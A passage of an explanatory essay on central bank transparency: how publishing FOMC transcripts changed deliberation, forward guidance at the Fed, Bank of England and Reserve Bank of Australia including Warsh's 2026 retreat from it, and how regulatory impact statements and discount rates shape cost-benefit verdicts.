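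Some of the percentages reflect small absolute changes. The 48 percent rise is about four extra numbers in a newcomer's economic remarks, up from an average of about eight. The 78 percent rise in the policy discussion is fewer than two extra numbers per meeting. Agreement rose by only about three percentage points, and the evidence for that rise is fragile. When the authors used Meade and a co-author's record of who disagreed, instead of their calculated probability, they found no clear difference between newcomers and veterans. The fall in questions and statements is better evidence of conformity, although a member who asks fewer questions may simply have come with a prepared speech.

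The authors also checked whether newcomers and veterans had already been drifting apart before the change. They repeated the analysis on the earlier meetings as if the change had happened in October 1990. Almost nothing was statistically significant, but the estimate for numbers in the economic discussion was 47.5 percent, almost the same as the real result. The authors attribute this to noise because the estimate was very imprecise. That is plausible, but the result still makes the count of numbers weaker evidence of discipline than it first appears. The measure of remarks about data is stronger evidence, because it moved in the opposite direction on the false date.

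Warsh raised a different objection in a 2014 review of the Bank of England's transparency, arguing that inexperience would matter only during a member's first six months. When Hansen and colleagues left out each member's first few meetings, most of their results held, though some weakened.

### Which effect was stronger

Better preparation should make members' contributions more informative, while conformity should make them less so. To find the net effect, the authors measured influence much as early search engines ranked web pages. A member scored highly if other members, particularly influential ones, later took up the topics she had raised.

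After 1993, newcomers' influence relative to veterans rose by 1 to 6 percent on the next meeting's policy discussion, depending on how the authors measured similarity, and by 2 to 12 percent on Greenspan's own remarks. The second result matters more for policy because Greenspan rarely lost an argument over rates. The authors conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity, but they do not claim that American monetary policy improved.

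The influence measure may overstate newcomers' influence. It records whether a member's topics resemble what others discuss later, so a newcomer who copied the committee's usual topics could score well without persuading anyone. Newcomers did become more like their colleagues in the policy discussion, where the results were strongest. Copying explains less well the results for influence within a single meeting. Those results start from the economic discussion, where newcomers had become less like their colleagues, yet their influence on the committee still rose. The change in their influence on Greenspan within a meeting was much less certain. The study therefore gives reasonable support to the view that publication improved preparation, but weaker support to the claim that the benefits outweighed the costs.

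One practical recommendation is to publish the parts of a meeting for which members prepare and keep private the parts in which they think aloud. The Bank of England does roughly this. Its committee has tended to debate freely on one day and read out prepared positions on another, and in 2015 the Bank committed to releasing transcripts of only the second day.

### Did members stop disagreeing?

Ten years earlier, Meade and Stasavage had reached a gloomier conclusion in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). They examined whether each participant verbally accepted or opposed Greenspan's proposals between 1989 and 1997, and found that participants were less likely to voice disagreement after 1993, even allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. Their 2004 working paper reports the same result for proposals about the likely direction of future policy.

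The Fed had published votes both before and after 1993, which gave Meade and Stasavage a useful check. Releasing transcripts should not have changed votes, and it didn't. Participants also became less likely to argue against a proposal and then vote for it. Meade and Stasavage think the loss of open disagreement may have let Greenspan's views dominate. Alternatively, members may have dropped some objections they had never meant to back with a vote, which would be a smaller loss.

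The two studies differ partly because they make different comparisons. Meade and Stasavage compared the whole committee before and after the change, so something else around 1993 could explain part of their result. Hansen and colleagues removed changes that affected everyone equally, so they would miss any effect on dissent that was the same for veterans and newcomers. But when they compared the committee before and after 1993, the probability of agreement they calculated did not clearly change. *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (LSE, 2017), which describes another study of the same transcripts, reports that publication probably altered how members talked but did no lasting harm to how much they deliberated. On balance, there is better evidence that meetings became more scripted than that publication suppressed dissent.

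### Do the public records match the meeting?

Votes understate the disagreement on the Fed's rate-setting committee. Corrected figures for Meade's *The FOMC* (2005) show that between 1989 and 1997, voting members spoke against Chair Greenspan's rate proposal 11.8 percent of the time but cast only 7.5 percent of their votes against his policy. Participants without a vote in a given year objected 19.3 percent of the time. Meade suggests that members let small differences pass, worry that many dissents would weaken the institution, or feel they should support a chair who has to defend the decision before Congress.

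Minutes can cover more of the argument, but staff shorten and edit them. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Much Information Should Central Banks Share?* (2015), Egesdal, Gill and Rotemberg describe their comparison of the Fed's meeting summaries with the transcripts. The language of the two became much more similar after 1993. Most of the change came from how members spoke in meetings, rather than from staff writing more faithful summaries now that historians could check them. The minutes became a better guide to the meeting partly because members had begun to speak as if for the minutes. They talked more about "growth", "market" and "inflation", which the summaries had always mentioned often, and used the word "think" much less.

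Apel, Blix Grimaldi and Hull point out in *How Much Information Do Monetary Policy Committees Disclose?* (2022) that edited minutes may leave out information that would help to predict later decisions. Fischer, McCaughrin and colleagues (2023) used language models to analyse transcripts and staff briefing papers, which the Fed withholds for five years, and estimated how much better markets could have predicted interest rates if they had seen these documents immediately. The improvement was substantial, mostly when the Fed was cutting rates. In the recessions of 2001 and 2008, markets could have foreseen up to 1.25 percentage points of additional cuts six months ahead. This shows that the public record left out information relevant to where rates were going, but not that the minutes misreported the debate, since part of the advantage may have come from the staff's forecasts.

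Even a complete transcript can omit the conversation that decided the outcome. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Calomiris (2020) argues that members negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting, and notes that regional bank presidents cast 72 of the 76 dissenting votes between 1994 and 2013. The other four came from governors, who work in the same buildings as the chair. Private conversations limit what an overseer can learn from the transcript about who changed whose mind, but they do not make the published reasons false, since Greenspan may have given the governors the same arguments he gave the committee. These conversations probably don't explain the findings of Hansen and colleagues, whose results became stronger when they left out every governor except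 Greenspan.

### Do published reasons predict decisions?

If a member acts on her stated reasons, those reasons should help outsiders predict what she will do when the facts change. The Bank of England's new minutes soon provided an example. In November 2025 its governor, Andrew Bailey, voted to hold the rate at 4 percent because he wanted confirmation that the slowdown in inflation would last, Reuters reported. At the next meeting, after inflation had cooled, he voted for a cut, and the committee lowered the rate to 3.75 percent by 5 votes to 4, according to a Reuters summary carried by the American radio station WSAU. A careful reader of the November minutes would have known which evidence to watch. But this is only one case, and economic forecasters might have expected the cut anyway.

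At the Fed, most members' reasons are probably less useful than the chair's for predicting rate decisions. The University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that the chair's preferred change in rates has historically passed almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences had only weak effects. Readers of nineteen detailed explanations would learn more about the range of opinion than about the next rate decision, unless one of the explanations came from the chair.

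Researchers have recently tried to predict the committee's decisions by having language models play its members. In *FedSight AI* (2025), by Hou, Rao and colleagues, the simulated members read economic indicators and the Beige Book, a Fed survey of regional business conditions, then debated the options and voted. The system matched 93.75 percent of the decisions in 2023 and 2024, or 15 of 16 if it covered every scheduled meeting. Always predicting no change would have been right at nine of those 16 meetings. In *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025), the simulated members see one another's decisions and revise their own over several rounds.

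High accuracy in such a simulation is weak evidence that published reasons are informative. The FedSight agents worked largely from information about the economy, so their success suggests that the Fed responded fairly regularly to economic conditions, whatever reasons it gave. The models may also have learned the meetings' outcomes from their training data. A more direct test would run the same agents on decisions made after the models' training ended, once with the committee's earlier minutes and once without them. Any improvement from adding the minutes would measure how much the published reasons add to what a reader could infer from the economy alone.

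## Forward guidance on interest rates

Forward guidance is a central bank's public statement about the likely future path of its interest rate. It may name a date or a condition, such as a level of unemployment, but often it is only a hint. In June 2025, some months after a series of cuts, the Federal Reserve (2025) wrote of "the extent and timing of additional adjustments" to its rate, and experienced readers took "additional" to mean that the next move would probably be another cut.

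### How a statement changes borrowing costs

A central bank controls only very short-term interest rates, while a family with a mortgage or a firm building a factory often borrows for years at a fixed rate. The longer rate depends on what lenders expect the central bank to do in the meantime. An investor with two years to wait can buy a two-year bond, or buy a one-year bond now and another next year. If neither choice is to be obviously better, the yields have to satisfy, roughly:

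two-year yield = (this year's one-year rate + next year's expected one-year rate) ÷ 2

If investors expect the central bank's rate to be 4 percent this year and next, the two-year yield is 4 percent. If the bank then persuades them that next year's rate will be 3 percent, the yield falls to 3.5 percent today, before the bank has changed its rate. Actual yields also include some extra return for risk, so guidance may lower them a little further by making rates more predictable.

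Forward guidance is most useful when a central bank has cut its rate almost to zero and wants to stimulate the economy further. The Fed made guidance a regular practice in December 2008 for that reason. Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that bond yields responded significantly to changes in expected Fed policy on days when the Fed issued statements, and that the financial crisis did not end this response.

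### Forecasts and promises

A central bank that says rates will stay low may be only forecasting what it will do, or it may be publicly committing itself to a future action. Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, called the first kind of guidance "Delphic", after the oracle that foretold events, and the second "Odyssean", after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens.

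Campbell and colleagues express the difference by splitting the Fed's interest rate into two parts:

interest rate = usual response to economic conditions + deviation from the usual response

A central bank gives Delphic guidance when it describes the economic outlook and how it normally reacts to it, and Odyssean guidance when it promises to depart from that normal reaction. Suppose the bank's rate is zero in a deep recession, and it would normally respond to the expected recovery by raising the rate to 2 percent next year. The two-year yield is then about 1 percent. If the bank promises to stay at zero next year whatever happens, and investors believe it, the yield falls to zero and people have more reason to borrow and spend now.

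By next year, the promise to keep rates low has already had its effect, and the bank would rather raise its rate to 2 percent. Campbell and colleagues pointed out in a draft of their paper that circumstances will tempt the Fed to break such a promise, because its usual response is by definition the one it prefers. The independent central bank, which was supposed to solve Kydland and Prescott's problem of credible commitment, therefore faces that problem itself.

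Listeners often cannot tell which kind of guidance they are hearing. In early 2012 the Fed said it expected to keep its rate near zero until at least late 2014. Charles Evans, then president of the Chicago Fed and a co-author of the paper, asked in a speech that March whether this was a promise to hold the rate down for longer than usual or a forecast of low inflation and high unemployment (Evans, 2012). A shopkeeper who hears a promise of cheap credit has a reason to expand, but if she hears a forecast of two more bad years, she may put off hiring. Campbell, Fisher and colleagues note that before the crisis, forecasters predicted lower unemployment after news that rates would be higher than expected. Higher rates should raise unemployment, so the forecasters had probably inferred that the Fed knew something good about the economy.

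Evans proposed that the Fed replace the date with a condition and keep its rate exceptionally low while unemployment was above 7 percent. The Fed adopted a version of this in December 2012, with an unemployment threshold of 6.5 percent and a limit on expected inflation.

### A standard set in advance

Most of the reasons a central bank publishes concern a decision it has just made, whereas forward guidance concerns future decisions. A legislator can compare a later decision with the guidance and ask what changed, without waiting two years to see the effect on prices. Guidance leaves the bank free to change course if it explains why, as do the general principles that Schauer thought reasons create.

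A good explanation depends on whether the central bank's guidance was a forecast or a promise. A bank that departs from its forecast should be able to point to news that altered the outlook, while a bank that made a promise should have kept it or should admit that it didn't. If the original wording was vague, officials can decide afterwards which it was, taking credit for keeping a promise if rates stay low and calling it only a forecast if rates rise.

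Guidance also gives a central bank a reason to keep a policy that has become unwise. People have borrowed based on what it said, investors will lose money if it reverses course, and officials will look foolish. These pressures can arise even when the guidance was only a forecast. Harsher punishment from overseers for departing from guidance strengthens the motive to stick to it, so a duty to be consistent can work against the bank's mandate.

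The American inflation of 2021 is the main evidence that forward guidance can delay a central bank's response to changed conditions. In September 2020 the Fed said it would hold its rate near zero until the economy reached maximum employment and inflation was at 2 percent and on course to exceed it moderately for some time. It did not raise the rate until March 2022, when consumer prices were rising by about 8 percent a year. Romer and Romer (2026), in *An Early Retrospective on Monetary Policy in the Powell Era*, conclude that the bar for using guidance should be high, since it "can be a barrier to reacting quickly to changed conditions". Athanasios Orphanides, a former member of the ECB's governing council, argues in *The Forward Guidance Trap* (2023) that the Fed and the ECB both fuelled inflation by withdrawing their monetary support too slowly after the pandemic.

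The delay's effect on inflation is less clear. Employ America's *In Defense of the 2020 Fed Framework's Emphasis on Full Employment* (2025) estimates that raising rates two or three meetings earlier would have made little difference to inflation, partly because the Fed later raised them so fast. Employ America campaigns for full employment, but its argument doesn't depend on that. In *Did the Federal Reserve's 2020 Policy Framework Limit Its Response to Inflation?* (2024), Romer and Romer examined the Fed's new 2020 strategy as well as its guidance, and put some of the blame for the delay on the strategy's move away from raising rates before inflation appeared.

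### The Bank of England's 7 percent threshold

Mark Carney became governor of the Bank of England in July 2013, when its rate had been 0.5 percent for more than four years. On August 7 the Bank announced that it did not intend to raise the rate at least until unemployment, then 7.8 percent, had fallen to 7 percent. It expected this to take until 2016.

The Bank attached three escape clauses, known as knockouts. The guidance would lapse if the committee thought inflation would more likely than not be at least half a point above the 2 percent target in 18 to 24 months, if the public's expectations of inflation drifted from the target, or if the Bank's financial stability committee judged that low rates were a serious danger that it could not contain by other means. The Bank also insisted that 7 percent was a threshold, not a trigger, so reaching it would make the committee reconsider the rate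 without obliging it to act.

Unemployment fell much faster than the Bank had forecast. It was 7.1 percent in figures published in January 2014 and went below 7 percent in April, about two years early. The economy was growing faster than the Bank had expected, and firms were taking on more workers for each extra unit of output. In February 2014, without waiting for unemployment to reach the threshold, Carney replaced it with looser guidance. He said that the economy still had spare capacity to use up and that rate rises, when they came, would be gradual.

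In June he said that a rise could come sooner than markets expected, then sounded more cautious before Parliament's Treasury Committee less than two weeks later. Pat McFadden, a Labour member of the committee, compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend". The rate stayed at 0.5 percent until August 2016, when the Bank cut it after the vote to leave the European Union. The Bank first raised the rate in November 2017, when unemployment was 4.3 percent.

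The Bank's forecast of unemployment was badly wrong, but a homeowner who concluded in 2013 that rates would stay low for about three years was right. The Bank kept its word, because it had never said it would raise rates when unemployment fell to 7 percent. The threshold was still useful to Parliament, which could ask what the Bank had misunderstood when its forecast proved wrong. But the threshold was a poor measure of whether the interest rate was right, and the Bank, which had chosen it, was able to drop it after six months without asking anyone.

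### Australia and the year 2024

The Reserve Bank of Australia cut its rate to 0.1 percent in November 2020. From February 2021 the bank said in its monthly statements that it would not raise the rate until actual inflation was sustainably within the target range of 2 to 3 percent. It added that the board did not expect this "until 2024 at the earliest". The bank reinforced this guidance by buying government bonds to hold the yield on those maturing in April 2024 at about 0.1 percent.

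The condition was reasonable, but many people remembered only the date. By October 2021 inflation was rising and investors no longer believed the forecast. The bank stopped defending its bond yield target, the yield jumped, and in November the bank formally abandoned the target. On May 3, 2022, with inflation at 5.1 percent, it raised its rate for the first time in more than eleven years. Eleven more rises took the rate to 4.1 percent by June 2023. If the lender passed on four percentage points in full, a household with a variable-rate mortgage of 500,000 Australian dollars would pay about 20,000 dollars more in interest a year.

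In November 2022 the governor, Philip Lowe, told a Senate committee he was sorry that people had acted on what the bank said and now regretted it. He maintained that the guidance had been conditional, but accepted that the bank had not made the conditions clear. An internal review published the same month acknowledged that the public had focused on the date.

The government had meanwhile appointed three outside experts to review the bank. Their report, published in April 2023, made 51 recommendations, including a specialist board to set interest rates, fewer meetings and a press conference after each one. In July the government announced that Michele Bullock would replace Lowe when his seven-year term ended in September. Lowe's two predecessors had each received a three-year extension. The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, presented the change as a chance for fresh leadership, not as a punishment.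 Critics also blamed the bank for keeping inflation too low before the pandemic, so it is impossible to say how much the guidance contributed to Lowe's departure.

Even so, Lowe's case comes closer to full accountability in Bovens's sense than anything that followed the British threshold. Lowe had to explain himself, senators questioned him, and he lost the chance of an extension, all without the government using its legal power to overrule the bank. Once inflation had arrived, the bank was right to raise rates before 2024, because waiting would have made things worse. Its mistake was to give the date so confidently. But the case can also teach officials the wrong lesson, because giving no guidance is safer for a governor's career than giving better guidance.

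### The Fed stops giving guidance

The Federal Reserve dropped its forward guidance within a month of Kevin Warsh becoming chair. Its 132-word statement of June 17, 2026, approved 12 to 0, no longer suggested that the next move would be a cut, as Rugaber (2026) reported in *Federal Reserve keeps rate unchanged*. Warsh told reporters that the committee had agreed guidance was "not well suited to the current policy conjuncture". According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026), some members objected to guidance only at that moment, while others thought the Fed should not give it at all. Warsh left the long-term question to a task force on communications, which he expected to report by the end of the year.

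Some forward guidance survived because policymakers still publish their individual projections of the appropriate interest rate each quarter, as dots on a chart. Warsh declined to submit a projection but encouraged his 18 colleagues to continue, and nine of them projected a rate rise before the end of 2026. When a reporter pointed out that markets had taken this as guidance, Warsh replied that his colleagues had filled in their dots with pencils that had big erasers, suggesting that the projections could easily change.

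He gave his reasons most fully in *In Our Time* (2026), a speech at the Jackson Hole conference in August. One reason is that "quasi-commitments" on interest rates limit the committee's freedom to make the right decision later. To support this, he cited Romer and Romer on 2021, and research by the Fed economist Eric Engstrom suggesting that forecasters and investors are too slow to move away from the Fed's earlier projections.

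Forward guidance can also create what economists call the hall-of-mirrors problem. Central bankers look at market prices to learn what thousands of investors know about the economy. Suppose the Fed suggests its rate will be 3 percent next year and investors price bonds accordingly. If officials then treat the 3 percent in the bond market as independent confirmation, they are mistaking the effect of their own guidance for new information about the economy. Warsh thinks this makes errors more likely, and that people without financial assets suffer most from them, through inflation or lost jobs.

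This is a good argument against a central bank relying on market views that repeat its own guidance. It is a weaker argument against giving guidance, because investors who get none will still guess what the Fed will do, and their guesses will still affect prices. The Fed could also give guidance and then discount the part of the market's view that repeats it, although that is difficult in practice.

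Warsh has dropped statements about the future, and he has also declined to explain decisions already made. In June, a Financial Times reporter asked him why the committee hadn't raised rates that day, given what it said about inflation, and what it would need to see before raising them. Only the second question asked for guidance. He answered that he had nothing to add to the statement, in which the committee described the economy and promised to "deliver price stability" but did not explain the decision. After the July meeting, the Washington Examiner's *Fed's transparency playbook changing under Warsh* (2026) described frustration in the media and markets at his refusal to explain. In August he did say that a good majority had preferred to wait for more information, especially on supply chains, investment and geopolitics.

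### Fewer votes on interest rates

On October 28 Warsh announced that the committee would still meet eight times a year but would devote one meeting in 2027 to strategy, with no planned vote on rates. He expects two such meetings in 2028, which would leave six votes. The first strategy session is on October 26 and 27, 2027, and the year's last rate decision follows on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Sets Seven Rate Votes for 2027, Reserves October for Strategy* (2026). Warsh argued that the committee needs time to think about big, longer-term questions. Raw Story reported that most Fed officials seem to support the change because more evenly spaced votes would give them more data before each one.

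Former officials worry about the Fed voting less often while also explaining less. William English, who used to run the Fed's monetary affairs division, told The New York Times that a committee that meets very often can say little, since its next step will soon be visible, but that communication matters more when meetings are further apart. Donald Kohn, a former vice chair, argued that clearer signals would help the Fed avoid unusually large moves or emergency meetings, because markets cannot adjust in advance to concerns the Fed has not voiced.

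The economist Stefan Gerlach explains in *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?* (2026) that with fewer meetings the Fed has a larger gap to close at each one, because the rate it would ideally set drifts with the economy between meetings. If the ideal rate rose by two percentage points in a year, eight quarter-point rises would keep up with it, but with six votes, two of the rises would have to be half a point. Gerlach expects this to put more weight on speeches and interviews between meetings, contrary to what Warsh wants. He calls the change modest and notes that the committee could still move rates at a strategy meeting if it had to.

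### What markets have done since June

Critics predicted that silence would make markets more volatile and borrowing more expensive. George Pearkes, a strategist at Bespoke Investment Group, told Rugaber that mortgage rates might be a quarter of a percentage point higher than they otherwise would be. On a $400,000 loan, that would add about $1,000 a year in interest at first.

On the day of the June meeting, American shares fell 1.2 percent and the ten-year government bond yield rose from 4.43 to 4.49 percent, though it fell back the next day. The two-year yield, which follows expected Fed policy more closely, rose from 4.05 percent before the meeting to 4.16 percent the day after it, Rugaber reported. These moves are weak evidence about the effect of dropping guidance, because that same afternoon the Fed also published the nine dots that pointed to a rate rise.

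Over the next six weeks, some market interest rates rose more than they had in about 90% of the intervals between meetings over the past two decades. According to the Federal Reserve, Warsh said at his July press conference that the reduction in guidance "may have been a factor" and welcomed the change. He said investors were learning to "play the ball, not the referee". In October he told reporters that bouts of market volatility had not surprised the committee.

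This is not yet strong evidence for either side. Higher yields would fit Warsh's account if investors were responding to strong economic data, and his critics' account if investors were demanding compensation for uncertainty about the Fed. War in the Middle East and rising energy prices would have moved markets anyway. A better test would compare how far yields move when inflation and employment data are released with how far they move when Fed officials speak, both before and after June 2026. If Warsh is right, yields should respond more to the data and less to the speeches after that date.

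Warsh's own Jackson Hole speech is one piece of evidence against his position on forward guidance. He told the audience not to call it forward guidance, then said that the Fed would "have work to do" unless it was confident that inflation was falling fast enough. Semafor's *Fed chair Warsh's Jackson Hole speech eases investor fears* (2026) reported that investors then put higher odds on a September rate increase, and that analysts at the bank ING wrote that his words "smacked of forward guidance". The committee raised its rate in September.

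### Policy tool or accountability device

The history suggests that forward guidance is a policy tool that produces accountability as a side effect. The Fed, the Bank of England and the Reserve Bank of Australia all used it when their rates were near zero and they wanted to lower longer-term rates. No legislature demanded it from these banks as a way to check their work. The banks themselves chose the wording, the escape clauses and when to stop.

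The side effect can still be valuable, and Adam Posen, a former member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, thinks the Fed is now avoiding it. In *Warsh's hawkish turn meets its skeptics* (Mueller, 2026), he describes a chair's last-minute, non-transparent decisions as "avoiding accountability for your past mistakes". He adds that such decisions make it hard for outsiders to see whether the bank is learning.

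Warsh answers that people should judge the Fed by whether it delivers stable prices and full employment, which he calls the only true test of its credibility. He quoted the test pilot Chuck Yeager: "At the moment of truth, there are either reasons or results." Results matter more than eloquence, but they arrive slowly and depend on wars, energy prices and luck as well as the Fed's judgement. Until the results are clear, Congress can judge the Fed only by its reasons, and a chair with a four-year term who made a serious mistake in his third year could be gone by then.

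A legislature that wanted this kind of accountability would have to require it. It could ask the bank's officials which developments would change their minds, but it should not ask for a date. Warsh objects that economists do not understand the economy well enough to answer with a formula. He is right, but officials can name the evidence they are waiting for without giving a formula, as Andrew Bailey did in the Bank of England's minutes of November 2025.

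## Regulatory impact statements

A regulatory impact statement is a published document that estimates a proposed rule's effects, costs and benefits and compares them with those of the alternatives. American agencies call theirs regulatory impact analyses, while the British government and the European Commission call theirs impact assessments. The Federal Reserve can raise interest rates without one, but an American agency proposing to make factories spend a billion dollars on filters usually has to publish its estimates, and anyone who doubts them can redo the arithmetic.

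### From a problem to a number

Suppose an agency wants to reduce the fine soot from metal foundries (the figures here are invented). Its statement begins with the problem: foundries do not pay for the illness their soot causes, so they have little reason to prevent it. The agency then lists the alternatives: change nothing, require filters at every foundry, or require them only at the largest. Engineers and epidemiologists estimate the effects of each. Filters at every foundry would cost $1 billion to install, last ten years and prevent 14 deaths a year.

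Economists compare deaths with dollars using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for slightly more safety. In an example from Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, people will pay $10 on average to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, so the value is $10 × 100,000, or $1 million. American agencies use figures above $10 million. At a round $10 million, the filters are worth $140 million a year.

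The foundries pay now, but the benefits arrive over ten years. Analysts therefore discount later benefits, which means counting them for less the further off they are. At a discount rate of 7 percent, $107 next year counts the same as $100 today. The net present value of a rule is the sum of its discounted benefits minus its cost:

net present value = B₁ ÷ (1 + r) + B₂ ÷ (1 + r)² + … + Bₙ ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ − C

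Here C is the cost today, B₁ is the benefit after one year, n is the number of years and r is the discount rate. For the filters, C is $1 billion and each of the ten yearly benefits is $140 million.

| Discount rate | Value today of ten years' benefits | Net present value |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $983 million | −$17 million |
| 3% | $1,194 million | +$194 million |
| 2% | $1,258 million | +$258 million |

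The rule fails the cost-benefit test at a discount rate of 7 percent and passes at 3 percent, although it costs the same and saves the same people in both cases. The result changes at about 6.6 percent.

The last step is to compare the alternatives. Suppose that filters at only the largest foundries would cost $600 million and prevent 12 deaths a year. This narrower rule has a net present value of $243 million at 7 percent and $424 million at 3 percent, which is higher than the wider rule's at both rates. An agency that left it out could truthfully report that the wider rule's benefits exceed its costs at 3 percent, but readers would not learn that a cheaper rule would prevent most of the same deaths. The net figure also would not show that two people a year would die under the narrower rule whom the wider one would save.

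### Who sets the discount rate

In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to do these calculations in Circular A-4. Under the September 2003 version, agencies should report results at both 3 and 7 percent. The lower rate approximates how ordinary savers trade present money against future money, and the higher rate approximates the return on private investment that a rule might displace. An agency with a rule like the one for foundries would have to publish both results and defend its choice.

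The Biden administration replaced that version in November 2023. Its circular dropped the 7 percent rate and set a default of 2 percent, falling gradually to 1.1 percent for effects in 2164 to 2172, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The April draft had proposed 1.7 percent, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The new circular also recommended counting effects outside the United States and giving more weight to gains and losses for poorer people. On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. Agencies in 2026 were therefore back to 3 and 7 percent.

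EDGI, a network that monitors federal environmental data, reports a legal objection, based on the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, to the reversal of the 2023 revision. One clause of an executive order undid the revision, which had gone through public comment and review by eight invited peer reviewers. One of the reviewers, Cordes (2026), has published his assessment.

Economists can settle part of the argument over discount rates with evidence. The 3 percent rate was meant to reflect the real return on long-term government debt, and one common measure of that return has been below 3 percent in every quarter since 2003, according to a defence of the lower rate published by the American Economic Association. But bond prices don't measure what a government owes to people who are not yet born. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget* calls the rate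 "a normative policy choice made by the analyst", and over long periods that choice largely determines the result. A benefit of $1 million in a hundred years is worth about $138,000 today at 2 percent, $52,000 at 3 percent and $1,150 at 7 percent.

### Who checks the statements

Government departments have a motive to make their own rules look better than they are. In *Taming Leviathan*, a critique of British regulation, Kingman and Vadera (2026) point out that the costs of a rule fall on businesses, consumers and public services rather than on the department's own budget. Governments have responded by asking a second body to check the department's figures.

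In Washington this body is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of OMB. President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981 required an impact analysis for rules with an annual effect of $100 million or more and, where the law allowed, barred agencies from regulating unless the benefits outweighed the costs. President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993, which is still the basis of the system, sets a looser test, that benefits must "justify" costs. It also requires agencies to disclose publicly which changes they made at OIRA's suggestion. OIRA can return a draft rule for more work. In February 2025 President Trump extended OIRA's review to the independent agencies, though not to the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

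The outside experts on Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee publish opinions on whether departments' impact assessments are good enough. Ministers can proceed after a bad opinion, though with some embarrassment. The committee also tracks whether departments later review the effects of their rules, which the law often requires within five years. Its chair counted 40 overdue reviews in November 2026, down from 47 in May (Gibson 2026, *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations*). Until departments finish those reviews, nobody can tell how accurate the estimates in the original assessments were.

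The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, made up of Commission officials and outside recruits, examines draft impact assessments before the Commission proposes a law. Its verdict can be positive, positive with reservations or negative. According to Bruegel, a Brussels research institute, committees of the European Parliament and working groups of the Council, where national governments sit, also scrutinise the assessments. The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2026) complains that the board reports the same faults year after year, including poorly defined problems. It wants the board's scrutiny to stop unjustified rules.

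OIRA is the most powerful of these checkers and the least independent, since it works for the president whose appointees wrote most of the rules it reviews. That makes it good at enforcing the president's priorities, but not necessarily at improving the analysis.

### How good the statements are

Researchers have evaluated many impact statements and found their quality poor. *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?* (2007), by Robert Hahn and Patrick Dudley, reviewed 74 analyses that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) produced between 1982 and 1999. Many lacked basic information such as the rule's net benefits or a comparison of alternatives.

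In *Continuity, Change, and Priorities* (2013), Jerry Ellig, Patrick McLaughlin and John Morrall similarly scored the statements for major rules that American agencies proposed in 2008, 2009 and 2010. They gave each statement zero to five points on each of twelve questions about how open the analysis was, how good it was and whether the agency had used it. A typical statement earned roughly half of the 60 available points. Liberal-leaning agencies tended to write better analyses under President Bush, and conservative agencies under President Obama. The three concluded that an agency close to the administration's priorities can get its rules through with weaker analysis, which would make the statements least effective as a check when political pressure to regulate is strongest.

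They found by far the worst analysis in rules about how the government spends or collects money, perhaps partly because the method suits such rules badly. A tax rule mainly moves money from some people to others, and in a standard calculation those gains and losses cancel out. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck 2026) quotes Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who would exempt tax and transfer rules from the White House requirements.

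### Whether the analysis changes the rule

The quality of a statement does not show whether it improved the decision, since even a well-written one could be a justification that economists supplied after their superiors had decided. Hahn and Paul Tetlock reviewed the research in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (2008) and found little evidence of substantial improvement. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because nobody can observe what the same agency would have done without an economist.

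Case studies are more encouraging. *Economic Analyses at EPA* (1997), edited by Richard Morgenstern, traced the history of twelve EPA rules and concluded that analysis had helped to lower the cost of all twelve and raise the benefits of five. In the best-known case, the EPA cut the lead permitted in leaded petrol from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.1 in 1985, after its economists had shown that the gains to children's health and to car engines far exceeded the refiners' costs. But some of the contributors had worked at the agency, and twelve selected cases cannot show how often analysis improves rules.

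Impact statements look less effective in broader samples. *The Triumph of Regulatory Politics* (Stuart Shapiro and Morrall, 2012) compared about a hundred major American rules and found that those with more informative analyses did not have higher net benefits. The rules with the highest net benefits were those that had attracted few public comments and that agencies had not rushed out at the end of a presidency. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, looked at 85 draft rules that agencies had changed or withdrawn, or that OIRA had sent back, and judged that OIRA had significantly affected 25 of them. That is a lot of influence for a small office, but the sample left out drafts that passed without changes, and OIRA may have pressed for changes unrelated to the analysis.

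The timing of the analysis explains some of the disappointment. Christopher Carrigan and Shapiro argue in *What's Wrong with the Back of the Envelope?* (2017) that agencies often start the analysis after they have settled on a policy, and that the results are too complicated for outsiders to challenge. Carrigan and Shapiro would prefer early, rough estimates of several options. For the foundries, one page comparing the wide and narrow rules before the decision would have been more useful than 300 pages on the wide rule after it.

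None of this justifies abolishing impact statements, which are cheap. In 1997 the Congressional Budget Office put the average cost of an American analysis at about $570,000. If a rule costs the economy $100 million a year, an analysis that improves it by one percent pays for itself within the first year.

### Value choices inside the numbers

The deeper complaint about impact statements concerns their honesty more than their usefulness. Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argued in *Priceless* (2004) that cost-benefit analysis presents moral and political judgements as technical results. The estimate that the foundry rule would lose $17 million depends on assuming that a death prevented in ten years' time counts for about half of one prevented today, that a life is worth $10 million, and that a dollar matters as much to a foundry's owner as to a poor family next door. Someone who reads the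 figure may think that economists have found the rule wasteful. Few citizens would recognise those assumptions as choices, let alone know where to object to them.

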